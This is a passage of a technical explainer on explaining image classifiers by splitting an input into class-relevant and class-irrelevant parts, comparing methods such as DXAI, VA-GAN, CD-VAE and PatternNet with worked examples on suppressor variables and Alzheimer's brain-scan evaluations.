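# Splitting an input into class-relevant and class-irrelevant parts to explain a classifier

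## What does it mean to split an input into a class-relevant and a class-irrelevant part?

Splitting an input into a class-relevant and a class-irrelevant part is a way to explain an image classifier's decisions. A classifier is a neural network trained on many images that people have labelled, and it assigns an image to one of several classes, such as cat or dog. It returns a probability for each class, and its decision is the class with the highest probability. Given a photograph of a cat, a network with the classes cat, dog and wild animal might return 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. These numbers don't show whether the fur, the ears or the sofa behind the animal produced them, and the network's many internal weights are no easier to interpret.

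Splitting methods look for the answer by taking the image apart. They write an image x as a sum:

x = x_irr + x_rel

The class-irrelevant part, x_irr, should carry no information about the class. The class-relevant part, x_rel, is x minus x_irr, and it should contain the evidence for the class. If x is a photo of a cat on a sofa, x_irr would ideally show an animal that could equally be a cat, a dog or a fox, with the same pose, lighting and sofa. *DXAI* (Kadar and Gilboa, 2024) calls x_irr class-agnostic and x_rel class-distinct, and other papers use other names.

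Any image can serve as x_irr in the equation, because x_rel can be set to the input minus x_irr. A splitting method is therefore defined by the condition it puts on x_irr, and "no class information" can be defined in several ways.

### Dividing the score and dividing the image

The usual way to explain an image classifier is with a saliency map, or heatmap, which gives each pixel one number for its importance to the decision. Many saliency maps come from attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, defines attribution as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from the features of the input. An attribution method therefore divides up the classifier's score. For example, one pixel might get 0.004 of a cat score of 0.96 and its neighbour 0.001. A split instead divides the image itself into two parts, both made of colours and shapes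 that a person can look at.

Kadar and Gilboa also turn a saliency map into a sum of two images, as a baseline for their own method. They rescale the map so that every pixel has a weight w between 0 and 1, then take w·x as the class-relevant part and (1 − w)·x as the rest. The two parts add up to x, as required. But this method still selects pixels, and an example with a single pixel shows its limitation.

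A colour image is an array of height × width × 3 numbers, with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel (Lu, 2026, *Generative Models*). On the common scale from 0 to 255, a pixel on a red pepper might be (200, 40, 30). Suppose the classifier sorts peppers by colour. The pixel's brightness reflects the pepper's shading and shape, which peppers of every colour share, while its redness is the evidence for the class. A simple way to separate the two is to average the three numbers, which gives 90, and let x_irr be the grey pixel (90, 90, 90). Then x_rel is (110, −50, −60), which adds red and removes green and blue. Pixels of the same brightness on other peppers can be split in the same way.

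| Pixel on a | x | x_irr | x_rel |
|---|---|---|---|
| red pepper | (200, 40, 30) | (90, 90, 90) | (110, −50, −60) |
| yellow pepper | (130, 120, 20) | (90, 90, 90) | (40, 30, −70) |
| green pepper | (60, 150, 60) | (90, 90, 90) | (−30, 60, −30) |

Nobody could tell from the x_irr column which pepper a pixel came from. Each pixel belongs partly to both parts.

Weighting the red pixel by w = 0.8 instead gives the two parts (160, 32, 24) and (40, 8, 6), a lighter and a darker version of the same red. Any weight strictly between 0 and 1 leaves red in both parts because it scales all three numbers equally. A weight of 1 puts the whole pixel, including its shading, into x_rel.

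Grey was chosen by hand in this example, and it could be a bad choice. If yellow peppers are usually paler than red ones, brightness is also evidence of the class, so the grey pepper still contains some class information. A neutral pepper also doesn't have to be grey. For one of the classifiers that Kadar and Gilboa explained, the neutral peppers were a mixture of orange and red.

### Evidence that fills the whole image

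Kadar and Gilboa argue that in three situations a viewer learns little from a saliency map. In each, the evidence is dense, meaning it covers much of the image.

One is an object that takes up much of the picture and has many features that all contribute to the decision. Their example is telling photographs of women from photographs of men, where lips, eyelashes, eyebrows, hair, beard and chin may all count. They write that a saliency map for such an image either highlights a few dominant spots or covers most of the picture evenly, depending on the method.

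A correct saliency map of a red pepper marks the whole pepper. The viewer already knows that the pepper matters, and the map does not show that its redness does.

In the remaining situation, a disturbance affects the whole image. Kadar and Gilboa set up two classes of face photographs, one clean and one with random noise added to every pixel. If two neighbouring pixels in a clean grey image have the values 120 and 118, and the noise adds 7 to the first and subtracts 11 from the second, the noisy image has 127 and 107. The obvious split puts 120 and 118 in x_irr and 7 and −11 in x_rel. No pixel is more important than another, so a correct saliency map would be blank.

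The argument is stronger for colour and noise than for scattered details. A saliency map of high enough resolution could mark every eyelash and every hair of a beard, so missing those details is a limitation of the maps that existing methods produce. For colour and noise, the limitation is in the format, because one number per pixel can express how much a pixel matters but not what about it matters. (An attribution method could assign a number to each colour channel, which would help with the peppers, but Kadar and Gilboa note that these methods typically show a single grey value.) The case for splitting is weaker when the evidence is in a few small places. Kadar and Gilboa grant that several saliency methods also do well at marking cars in aerial photographs.

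### The precedent of structure and texture

Image processing has long used sums of this kind, and Gilboa came to explanation from that field. The best-known example writes an image f as u + v, where u is the structure and v the texture. Horesh and Gilboa (2015), in *Separation Surfaces in the Spectral TV Domain for Texture Decomposition*, describe structure as the main large objects and texture as the fine detail, which usually repeats or oscillates, like the stripes of a zebra. The crudest method they mention is to blur the image, call the result u, and subtract it from f to get v. This works badly at outlines because blurring softens the edges of objects as well as the stripes, so parts of the edges end up in the texture.

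Better methods give every candidate pair a cost and look for the cheapest. Lanza, Morigi and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Variational Network for Image Decomposition*, state the standard form, which in the notation used here is to minimise

‖u‖_TV + λ‖v‖_G, subject to u + v = f.

The total variation ‖u‖_TV adds up how sharply the brightness changes from each pixel to its neighbours. It is low for an image of flat patches with few outlines. The G-norm ‖v‖_G, which Yves Meyer introduced, is low for patterns that swing rapidly above and below zero. The number λ sets how heavily texture is penalized relative to structure, so a small λ moves more of the image into v.

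Requiring the cartoon and texture parts to sum to the image doesn't determine the split either. *Cartoon-texture evolution for two-region image segmentation* (2022) calls the problem underdetermined, with many solutions. Lanza and colleagues write that the choice of λ strongly affects the result and that most people still choose it by trial and error. Horesh and Gilboa note that texture at one scale can be structure at a finer one, so whether a stripe counts as texture depends on the scale chosen.

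Class-relevance also depends on a prior decision about which classes to compare. Kadar, Brokman and Gilboa (2023) showed this in *Additive Class Distinction Maps using Branched-GANs* with synthetic images of a dark circle or rectangle, some with a small white rectangle inside. When they sorted the images by whether the white rectangle was there, their method put the white rectangle in the class-relevant part. When they sorted the images by the outline of the dark shape, the method put the dark shape there.

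Splitting an image by class relevance is harder than splitting it into structure and texture. Total variation can be computed from a single image, but no comparable formula measures how much evidence of a cat an image holds, so that has to be learned from examples. Learning from examples is also easier for structure and texture. Girometti, Aujol and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free structure-texture image decomposition by unrolling*, trained a network on 400 small synthetic images. They made each image by adding a known structure to a known texture, so the network had the right answer for both parts. A real photograph of a cat comes with only a label, and nobody has the right x_irr for it.

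### Networks that produce images

This is why the splitting methods rely on generative models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines these as neural networks that learn the probability distribution of a dataset well enough to produce new examples resembling the data. Three kinds of generative model are relevant here.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In a splitting method, the generator starts from an existing image instead of random numbers, sometimes together with a class. Training then doesn't require a healthy version of a particular patient's brain scan if the discriminator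 can check whether the generator's output looks like healthy scans in general.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, also has two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short code (strictly, a probability distribution over codes), and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training rewards close reconstructions and codes that stay near a simple standard distribution. The results tend to be blurry because, as Lai and colleagues explain, when several images share nearly the same code, the decoder can do no better than output their average. If the decoder's output serves as x_irr, any detail it fails to reproduce ends up in x_rel, whether or not that detail relates to the class, just as outlines end up in the texture when one subtracts a blurred image.

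A diffusion model is a network trained to reverse a process that adds noise to images in small steps until only noise is left. It makes a new image by starting from noise and removing a little at a time, which takes many passes through the network, while a GAN's generator needs only one. DXAI uses GANs, and Kadar and Gilboa suggest that diffusion models might improve on them.

### Explaining a classifier and explaining the data

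So far, "evidence for the class" has meant both what a given classifier uses and what separates the classes in the data. These can differ even when the classifier makes no mistakes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on synthetic images in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge both indicated the class. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images, but they found that it used only the objects at the edge. Such an image has two correct splits, depending on whether the aim is to explain the network or the data. To explain the network, x_rel should contain only the edge objects, and the central ones belong in x_irr because they make no difference to the output. To explain the data, x_rel should contain both.

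This applies to more than one network. Zhang and colleagues connect it to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally accurate models that use different information. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured the effect in 93,510 comparisons between models. Tree-based, linear and neural models that made equivalent predictions often disagreed about which features mattered, even when they were trained on the same examples. The disagreement was large by the usual statistical standard (a Cohen's d of 0.92). Explaining one accurate classifier to learn about the data therefore partly reveals the effect of choosing that classifier.

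Whether to explain the model or the data depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the features that produced it. Its two examples are credit scoring and biological discovery. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model used. A biologist looking for the genes behind a disease has little interest in how one particular model works, and wants to know about a relevant gene even if the model didn't use it.

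Explaining a medical image can require finding all the visible signs of a disease, including those a classifier ignores. In *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) point out that a classifier may ignore weaker signs of a disease when a stronger one provides the same information. In a scan with several lesions, some might then have no influence on the decision, and an explanation of the classifier would leave them out. Their method, VA-GAN, therefore uses no classifier. It learns from two sets of labelled images what to add to an image of one class to make it indistinguishable from images of the other. The 2023 method of Kadar, Brokman and Gilboa also works from labelled images alone.

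DXAI instead starts with a trained classifier, and it gives different splits for different classifiers. CD-VAE, from *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), also starts from the question of how little of an image a network needs to predict the class. A VAE produces x_irr, and the network classifies what is left.

Because of this difference, an x_irr from DXAI can show an obvious sign of the class and still be correct, as long as the classifier's output does not depend on that sign. The same sign would be an error in an x_irr from VA-GAN.

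## When does a part of an input carry no class information?

Three definitions of "no class information" are in use, and an x_irr can meet one but fail another. The same x_irr can therefore be right for DXAI and wrong for VA-GAN.

### Neutral, independent or unreadable

In DXAI, Kadar and Gilboa call an image class-agnostic if the trained classifier being explained assigns a probability of 1/c to each of its c classes. For example, if the classes are cat, dog and wild animal, each must get a probability of 1/3.

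Statistical independence gives a definition that doesn't require a classifier. The class-irrelevant part, x_irr, is independent of the label if it has the same distribution in every class. Someone who saw only x_irr could then do no better than guess the label from how common each class is. Independence is a property of a whole collection of images, so it can't be checked on a single image as neutrality can.

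Nobody can verify directly that the class-irrelevant part of a photograph, x_irr, is independent of the class, because that would require checking every possible pattern in it. Instead, one can train a new classifier on many such parts, using the labels of the original images, and test it on parts it has not seen. If it does no better than chance, it cannot read the class from x_irr. Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CD-VAE.

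For equally common classes, "unreadable" and "independent" would mean the same thing if one could try every possible classifier on unlimited data. In practice, a new classifier may fail to predict the class only because it is too simple or was trained on too few images. It can also appear to predict the class when the images hold no class information. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, trained linear classifiers on 800 synthetic images of 64 pixels each. When the images held no class information, accuracy was 0.6 on the training images and 0.5, which is chance, on other images. Only accuracy on unseen images is therefore evidence of leakage, meaning class information that remains in x_irr.

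Neutrality is easy to compute, but a classifier can also give equal probabilities to an input that contains a lot of class information. For example, a picture that is half cat and half dog may get 0.5 for each class. The neutral peppers that mixed orange and red may be a mild case of this.

When class sizes are unequal, equal class probabilities can indicate that an input contains class information. Suppose 90% of the scans in a hospital are healthy and a classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies. For a scan with no information about the disease, the classifier should return 0.9 for healthy and 0.1 for diseased. For it to return 0.5 for each, the scan must contain enough evidence to raise the odds of disease ninefold.

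### The nearest neutral image

Neutrality alone does not give a useful split, because a single neutral picture could serve as the x_irr of every photograph. Kadar and Gilboa therefore look for the neutral image closest to the input. Their minimisation problem is:

minimise d(x, x_irr), subject to p_i(x_irr) = 1/c for every class i.

p_i is the explained classifier's probability for class i. The distance d is the sum of the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels, and the L2 (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The class-relevant part is the smallest difference, as measured by d, between the input and a neutral input. Kadar and Gilboa do not assume that the problem has only one solution.

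An example with two pixels shows what this problem can get wrong. It comes from Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, who build each input as

x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1).

The label y is +1 or −1 here, with equal probability. (In the original, it can take any value between −1 and 1.) e is a random disturbance, such as a change in lighting, that adds the same amount to both pixels. We assume e follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in both classes.

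Pixel 1 is therefore y + e, and pixel 2 is e. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 recovers the label exactly, so the best linear classifier has weights w = (1, −1) and output w·x = y. The classifier is neutral when w·x = 0, that is, when the two pixels are equal.

If y = 1 and e = 2, then x = (3, 2), and by construction the true parts are x_rel = (1, 0) and x_irr = (2, 2). The neutral image nearest to x is (2.5, 2.5), under both straight-line distance and DXAI's combined distance. Its straight-line distance from x is 0.71, compared with 1 for the true x_irr, which is also neutral. Using (2.5, 2.5) as the irrelevant part leaves x_rel = (0.5, −0.5).

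This split assigns half of the evidence to pixel 2, with a negative sign, although pixel 2 is independent of the label. The missing half of the true evidence is in x_irr. For any input, the nearest neutral image has the value e + y/2 in both pixels. This value averages 2.5 in class +1 and 1.5 in class −1. The explained classifier cannot separate the classes from these images, but a new classifier that thresholds this value at 2 is right 69% of the time.

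(With the L1 distance alone, every image from (2, 2) to (3, 3) with equal pixels would be equally near. The true split would be one solution among infinitely many.)

The table compares this split of (3, 2) with others. The last column gives the accuracy of the best possible new classifier when given x_irr for many inputs. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| How to make x_irr | x_irr | x_rel | Output w·x_irr | New classifier |
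|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove the true evidence | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | 0 | 50% |
| take the nearest neutral image | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 69% |
| copy pixel 1 into pixel 2 | (3, 3) | (0, −1) | 0 | 84% |
| set pixel 1 to zero | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | −2 | 50% |
| shift class +1 onto class −1 | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | −1 | 50% |
| set both pixels to zero | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | 0 | 50% |

Copying pixel 1 into pixel 2 makes every image neutral, but the result still reveals as much about the label as pixel 1 alone would. Setting pixel 1 to zero instead makes the result independent of the label, but the explained classifier assigns it to class −1. Shifting images onto class −1 follows the convention of VA-GAN, which treats one class as the baseline and leaves its images unchanged.

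A blank image passes every test in the table, but it is useless as x_irr because x_rel is then the whole input, including the disturbance. Each definition therefore needs a second requirement, besides its condition on x_irr, that keeps x_rel small.

### Suppressor variables

Pixel 2 in this example is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the class that a classifier still uses because it helps cancel noise in another feature. The term is old in statistics, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) cites work on such variables from as early as 1941. The paper explains them through collider bias, a statistical link between two unrelated causes that appears once their common effect is known. Here the causes are the label and the disturbance, and their common effect is pixel 1. Pixel 2 alone carries no information about the class, but if pixel 1 is known to be 3, a pixel 2 value of 2 means class +1 and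 a value of 4 means class −1.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model still uses the patient's age to correct for that rise. They suggest that in photographs of animals, lighting, weather or an object that partly hides the animal could play the same role as age.

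The vector (0.5, −0.5) correctly describes the smallest change that leaves this classifier undecided. It includes pixel 2 because the classifier does use that pixel, and raising it from 2 to 4 with pixel 1 fixed turns the output from 1 to −1. But the vector misleads a viewer who takes x_rel to show what images of class +1 look like, and a picture of "the evidence for the class" encourages that reading. A doctor who saw age in the class-relevant part could easily conclude that the disease depends on age.

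Haufe and colleagues also question whether it makes sense to say that such a model bases its decision on the suppressor. The classifier uses pixel 2 to cancel out the effect of lighting, so a change in lighting alters both pixels but not the output.

### Why the nearest neutral image can look like noise

For a linear classifier, the shortest path to a neutral image is along the weight vector w. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call this vector the filter because it extracts the signal of interest from the measurements. In their example, one channel of a brain recording contains a brain signal plus the heartbeat, the other contains only the heartbeat, and the best filter is again (1, −1).

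A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the disturbance, and the cancelling can affect its weights more. In another of their examples, the classes differ only in channel 1, whose averages are 1.5 and −1.5, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1, even though its own correlation with the label is just 0.04. Using both channels raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

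The two-pixel example shows the same dependence. If the disturbance entered pixel 2 at double strength, the filter would have to change to (1, −0.5) to cancel it. For an input of class +1, the nearest neutral split would then give x_rel = (0.8, −0.4) instead of (0.5, −0.5), although the evidence for the class would still be (1, 0).

The nearest neutral image, meaning the nearest point on the decision boundary, sometimes gives the right answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a version of the example in which the noise in the two pixels has an adjustable correlation. The best classifier's weight on pixel 2 is proportional to that correlation, so the nearest neutral image leaves pixel 2 unchanged only if the noise is uncorrelated. This is unlikely in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are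 strongly correlated.

Kadar and Gilboa tested what happens with real images and a deep network. They set x_irr equal to the input and measured how far the classifier's probabilities were from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = (1/c) Σ (log(1/c) − log p_i).

D is zero when all the probabilities are equal. For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, it is about 1.62. The method changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers D most steeply, then repeats this step. This is gradient descent on a single image, without a generative model or any other images.

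The procedure quickly reached images with D below 0.000001, but the resulting x_rel looked like noise and had hardly any recognisable features. Kadar and Gilboa compare this to an adversarial attack, a small change to an image that alters a classifier's output while a person sees no meaningful difference.

In the two-pixel example, the same procedure moves (3, 2) along the filter and ends at (2.5, 2.5). This suggests that the noise arises partly because a deep network also has to cancel many disturbances, and the steepest route to a neutral image uses the mechanism that cancels them. Kadar and Gilboa point out that the problem is highly non-convex, meaning it has many local solutions where gradient descent can stop. Their evidence consists of example pictures, and they do not measure how meaningful each x_rel is.

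The noisy images are a problem for DXAI's definition as well as for gradient descent. They are neutral to a very high precision, while Kadar and Gilboa describe their own trained networks as reaching neutrality only approximately. The definition therefore does not explain the recognisable fur and beards in DXAI's results, which must come from how the method is trained.

### Matching whole distributions

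For a single image, requiring the changed image to look like a real member of the other class is not enough to prevent meaningless changes. In the two-pixel example, real images of class −1 have the form (e − 1, e), and the one nearest to (3, 2) is (2, 3). This image is realistic, since a disturbance of 3 would produce it, but the change in pixel 2 from 2 to 3 is meaningless.

The error shows up when the same rule changes many images. The rule raises pixel 2 by 1 each time, so pixel 2 averages 3 in the changed images but 2 in real images of class −1. A GAN's discriminator could detect this difference even though every changed image is realistic on its own.

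Suppose a map must turn the distribution of class +1 into the distribution of class −1, and that it changes the two pixels of an image by (d₁, d₂). The average image is (3, 2) in class +1 and (1, 2) in class −1, so the average change must be (−2, 0), whatever the map does to individual images.

This fixes the smallest possible average size of the change:

1. The length of a change is at least |d₁|, and it equals |d₁| only if d₂ is zero.
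2. The average of |d₁| is at least the absolute value of the average of d₁, which is 2.
3. The average length is therefore at least 2. Subtracting (2, 0) from every image attains this value, and because the disturbance has the same distribution in both classes, the result matches class −1 exactly.

A map that attains the minimum average length of 2 must have d₂ = 0 with probability one, so it leaves pixel 2 unchanged. The nearest-image rule makes shorter changes, of length 1.41, but it does not produce the right distribution.

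The minimal map takes (3, 2) to (1, 2). Stopping halfway gives (2, 2), the true class-irrelevant part. Moving images of class −1 halfway in the opposite direction also gives two pixels equal to e.

Both requirements are necessary. The shortest change involves the suppressor unless the changed images must match the distribution of the other class. If the change didn't also have to be small, a map could replace each image with an unrelated member of the other class, which would match the distribution perfectly without explaining anything. VA-GAN combines a discriminator with a penalty on the size of the change.

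The argument assumes that the disturbance has the same distribution in both classes, that the match is exact, and that the map is the smallest possible. If the images of class −1 came from a brighter room, the map would have to change pixel 2. This would correctly explain the data, because pixel 2 would then depend on the label, but it might not be what the user wanted to learn.

The lower bound is also informative only if the classes have different averages. Clean and noisy face photographs can have the same average image, in which case the bound is zero and rules nothing out. With real photographs, a discriminator has a limited number of examples and may not detect small differences between the distributions.

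Kadar and Gilboa argue informally that training on a whole dataset helps DXAI because the networks learn to produce features that confuse the classifier on average, which makes those features meaningful. The two-pixel example shows that this argument is incomplete. Adding (−1, 1) to every image of class +1 makes the classifier wrong every time, but it also changes the suppressor. DXAI's discriminator excludes this solution by providing a comparison with real images of the other class.

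### Filters, patterns and what remains in the residual

Another way to use the whole dataset avoids generative models. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish the filter from the pattern, the direction in which the data change with the class. In the two-pixel example the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). They proved that one can calculate the pattern from the filter and the data. For a model with one output, each pixel's entry is

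a_j = cov(x_j, w·x) / var(w·x).

The covariance in the numerator measures how much pixel j and the model's output vary together, and the denominator is the variance of the output. Here the output is y, which has a variance of 1. Pixel 1 is y + e, so its covariance with y is 1, and pixel 2 is e, so its covariance with y is 0. The pattern is therefore (1, 0). For the input (3, 2), multiplying the pattern by the output gives the true x_rel, (1, 0). In the brain example with weights (1, 2), the pattern is also proportional to (1, 0).

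The calculation works this well only if the classifier has learned to cancel the disturbance. Suppose a poorer classifier used only pixel 1, with the filter (1, 0). Its output is y + e, which has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with pixel 2, so its pattern is (1, 0.5). Pixel 2 has a weight of 0.5 in the pattern even though the classifier doesn't use it and it is independent of the label.

Replacing the classifier's output with the true label in the formula would restore (1, 0). In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) reject that option for their own method because the explanations would then describe the task rather than the model.

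For a given filter and dataset, the pattern is unique. The split itself is not. Kindermans and colleagues point out that infinitely many choices of x_rel reproduce the classifier's output and leave a remainder with an output of zero, and the first three rows of the table are examples. To rank such choices, they introduced a quality measure:

ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x))).

S(x) is an estimate of the class-relevant part, and x − S(x) is the remainder, or residual. The vector v holds new weights, trained to recover the classifier's output from the remainder as well as possible. If it recovers nothing, ρ is 1. This is the simplest form of the unreadability test, with a linear model as the new classifier. For the two-pixel data, ρ is 1 for the true split, 0.55 for the nearest neutral image, and 0.29 for copying pixel 1 into pixel 2.

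If the whole input counted as class-relevant, nothing could be recovered from the empty remainder, so ρ needs a second requirement. Kindermans and colleagues let the estimate of x_rel depend on the input only through the single number w·x. The drawback for a linear model is that x_rel is the same for every input except in strength and sign.

PatternNet extends the idea to deep networks by applying it to each neuron separately. Most neurons in these networks pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so PatternNet estimates one pattern for inputs that activate the neuron and another for the rest. It then works backwards from the output to the image, layer by layer, using the patterns in place of the weights.

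Kindermans and colleagues measured ρ in VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on 50,000 photographs not used to estimate the patterns. In the higher layers, the filter directions removed hardly more of the recoverable information than random directions did. The learned patterns removed much more throughout the network. This is good evidence that the difference between filter and pattern matters in deep networks. But the experiment tested each neuron's input only against that neuron's own output, so it doesn't show whether someone could still recognise the class from an image after subtracting PatternNet's result.

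The measure also misses any class information that a linear model cannot recover. In an example from Gjølbye and colleagues, two numbers are drawn at random around zero, and the label is +1 if they have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Each number is independent of the label, and a linear model learns nothing from the two together, yet the pair determines the label. A residual that contained both numbers would get a perfect ρ. Checking one pixel at a time, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues do in their criterion for important features, would also miss this dependence. For a split, x_irr as a whole must be independent of the label.

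Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternNet has shown weaknesses on benchmarks with suppressors and non-linear classes of this kind. Their alternative, PatternLocal, approximates the classifier by a linear model near one input and computes the pattern from nearby training examples. In one test, they added a disturbance to the two numbers and also supplied it separately as a third feature, which acted as a suppressor. PatternLocal gave that feature a value of almost zero, while three common attribution methods gave it substantial importance. PatternLocal needs enough training examples close to the input, which are scarce when an input has many pixels. It therefore works on a simplified image, such as one divided into a few regions, and loses the fine detail that a split into two full images is meant to provide.

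## Can the split be learned from labelled images alone?

VA-GAN (2017) and CD-VAE (2021) were early methods for learning a split from labelled images, without an existing classifier to explain. VA-GAN compares its x_irr with real images of another class. CD-VAE trains a new classifier on x_rel, but its training includes no check on whether x_irr also reveals the class, and in practice it does. Later methods, mostly for medical images, also use a healthy image plus a residual, and aim to improve how both are produced.

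### A map that makes patients look like the baseline

VA-GAN needs a baseline class, such as scans of healthy people, and a class of interest, such as scans of patients. A generator M takes a patient's image x and outputs a map M(x), which has a positive or negative number for every pixel. Adding the map to the image should remove the disease:

x_irr = x + M(x), and therefore x_rel = −M(x).

If a disease has darkened some region by 20, M(x) should be +20 there and x_rel should be −20.

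A second network D, the critic, gives every image a single score. Baumgartner and colleagues train the two networks on the objective

min_M max_D  E₀[D(x)] − E₁[D(x + M(x))] + λ‖M(x)‖₁,

where E₀ is an average over baseline images and E₁ an average over patients. The first two terms are the gap between the critic's average score for real baseline images and its average score for changed patient images. Training the critic widens this gap, and training the generator narrows it.

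The critic could widen any gap by multiplying all its scores by a large number. To prevent this, the method requires that two images a distance d apart differ in score by at most d. The widest gap a critic can then reach is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups, which is the smallest average distance that images must move to turn one group into the other. In the two-pixel example, a critic that scores each image as the negative of pixel 1 gives class −1 an average score of −1 and class +1 an average of −3. The gap is 2, which is the largest any permitted critic can reach. Subtracting 2 from pixel 1 in every image of class +1 closes the gap.

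The last term of the objective penalizes the total size of the change. In practice, training with the critic and this penalty only approximately meets the two requirements of the distribution-matching argument.

Baumgartner and colleagues set λ to 100, presumably with the norm averaged over all pixels instead of summed. Their brain scans have about 2.3 million voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), so changing any one voxel would then add only a tiny penalty. If the norm were a sum, the correct shift in the two-pixel example would narrow the gap by 2 but add a penalty of 200, so the best map would be no change at all.

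The critic has to be close to optimal for the gap to approximate the Wasserstein distance, so it gets five training updates for each generator update. This rises to 100 at the start of training and at regular intervals. Training on brain scans took about 24 hours on one graphics card. After that, the generator produces the map for a new scan in a single forward pass. But someone must already know that the scan belongs to a patient, because the generator has only received patients' images.

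The need for a baseline class is more restrictive. Healthy images can serve as the baseline for a disease because they lack it, but among cats, dogs and wild animals, no class is simply the absence of the others.

### Finding two squares under one label

Baumgartner and colleagues first tested VA-GAN on 10,000 synthetic images of 112 × 112 pixels. Half were "controls", which were images of blurred random noise. The "patients" had the same kind of noise plus two bright squares. One square was always in the centre. The other was at the lower right in one subtype of the disease and at the upper left in the other, and its position varied by up to five pixels. The methods were given the same label for both subtypes.

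The central square alone is enough to classify every image, so a classifier can ignore the other squares. VA-GAN was meant to solve this redundancy problem.

They compared it with three saliency methods applied to a trained classifier. Class activation mapping (CAM) combines the coarse feature maps near the end of the network. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients trace the classifier's output back to individual pixels. They also tried an additive map without a critic. For each image, this method searched for a small, smooth map that lowered the classifier's probability of disease as much as possible.

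The score was the normalised cross-correlation between each method's map and the true map, which is 1 if the maps are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table also gives the results of the brain-scan test described below.

| Method | Synthetic squares | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| VA-GAN | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| class activation mapping | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.13 |
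| guided backpropagation | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| additive map for each image, no critic | 0.06 | 0.11 |

VA-GAN found both squares consistently and followed their edges. The two methods that trace the output back to pixels mostly marked the central square, mainly its outline. CAM usually found both squares but blurred them.

The map without a critic, which scored 0.06, is the most informative comparison because, like VA-GAN, that method adds a map to the image and penalizes the map's size. It marked only edges. A classifier's output and a size penalty were therefore not enough to recover the evidence, which fits Kadar and Gilboa's later finding that gradient descent on a single photograph produces noise. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because VA-GAN has a critic and also learns one rule for thousands of images instead of solving each image separately.

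A saliency method can score poorly on this test and still explain the classifier correctly. If the classifier used only the central square, a map of that square is a correct explanation of the classifier, but it scores lower because it doesn't explain the data. The synthetic images also suit VA-GAN unusually well. Each patient image is noise plus a disease pattern that does not depend on the noise, so a correct additive split is guaranteed to exist.

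Correlation also does not depend on the overall strength of a map. A generator that removed only half the brightness of each square would score as well as one that removed all of it, but it would leave faint squares in x_irr that a new classifier could detect. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore good evidence about the shape of x_rel but weak evidence about leakage.

### Alzheimer's disease and an uncertain reference

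The brain test used 5,778 magnetic resonance scans of 1,288 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study that scans its participants repeatedly. The class of interest was Alzheimer's disease, and the baseline was mild cognitive impairment, a milder cognitive decline that sometimes precedes it. Signs that both groups share therefore belong in x_irr.

Baumgartner and colleagues chose this baseline because some participants had moved from one diagnosis to the other. For 50 such people in the test set, they aligned an early scan with a later one and subtracted one from the other to get an observed map of how each brain had changed. The generator was given only the later scan and predicted the change from it.

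VA-GAN's average correlation with the observed changes was 0.27, about twice the 0.13 of the next best method. Its maps showed shrinkage of the hippocampus and changes around the fluid-filled ventricles. In one patient with more advanced disease, they also showed changes in the temporal lobe. All of these are known effects of Alzheimer's disease. The saliency methods that trace the output back to pixels tended to mark only the hippocampus, the most predictive region.

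However, the subtracted scans are a poor standard. They also contain brightness differences between scanning sessions, alignment errors and the effects of ageing between scans, so even a map that showed the disease perfectly would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. VA-GAN can also learn the effects of ageing, and a map that included them could score higher without showing the disease more accurately. Baumgartner and colleagues write that it is hard to draw conclusions from these numbers.

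The scores changed substantially when *ICAM* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison. It used ADNI scans from only the stronger type of scanner, with a smaller training set and slightly different processing. It also compared the absolute values of the maps, so a region counted as correct even if the predicted change had the wrong sign. VA-GAN scored 0.65, up from 0.27, and integrated gradients scored 0.38. VA-GAN beat integrated gradients in both comparisons, but neither of its scores is a usable estimate of how much of the disease it finds.

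### Reconstruction against classification

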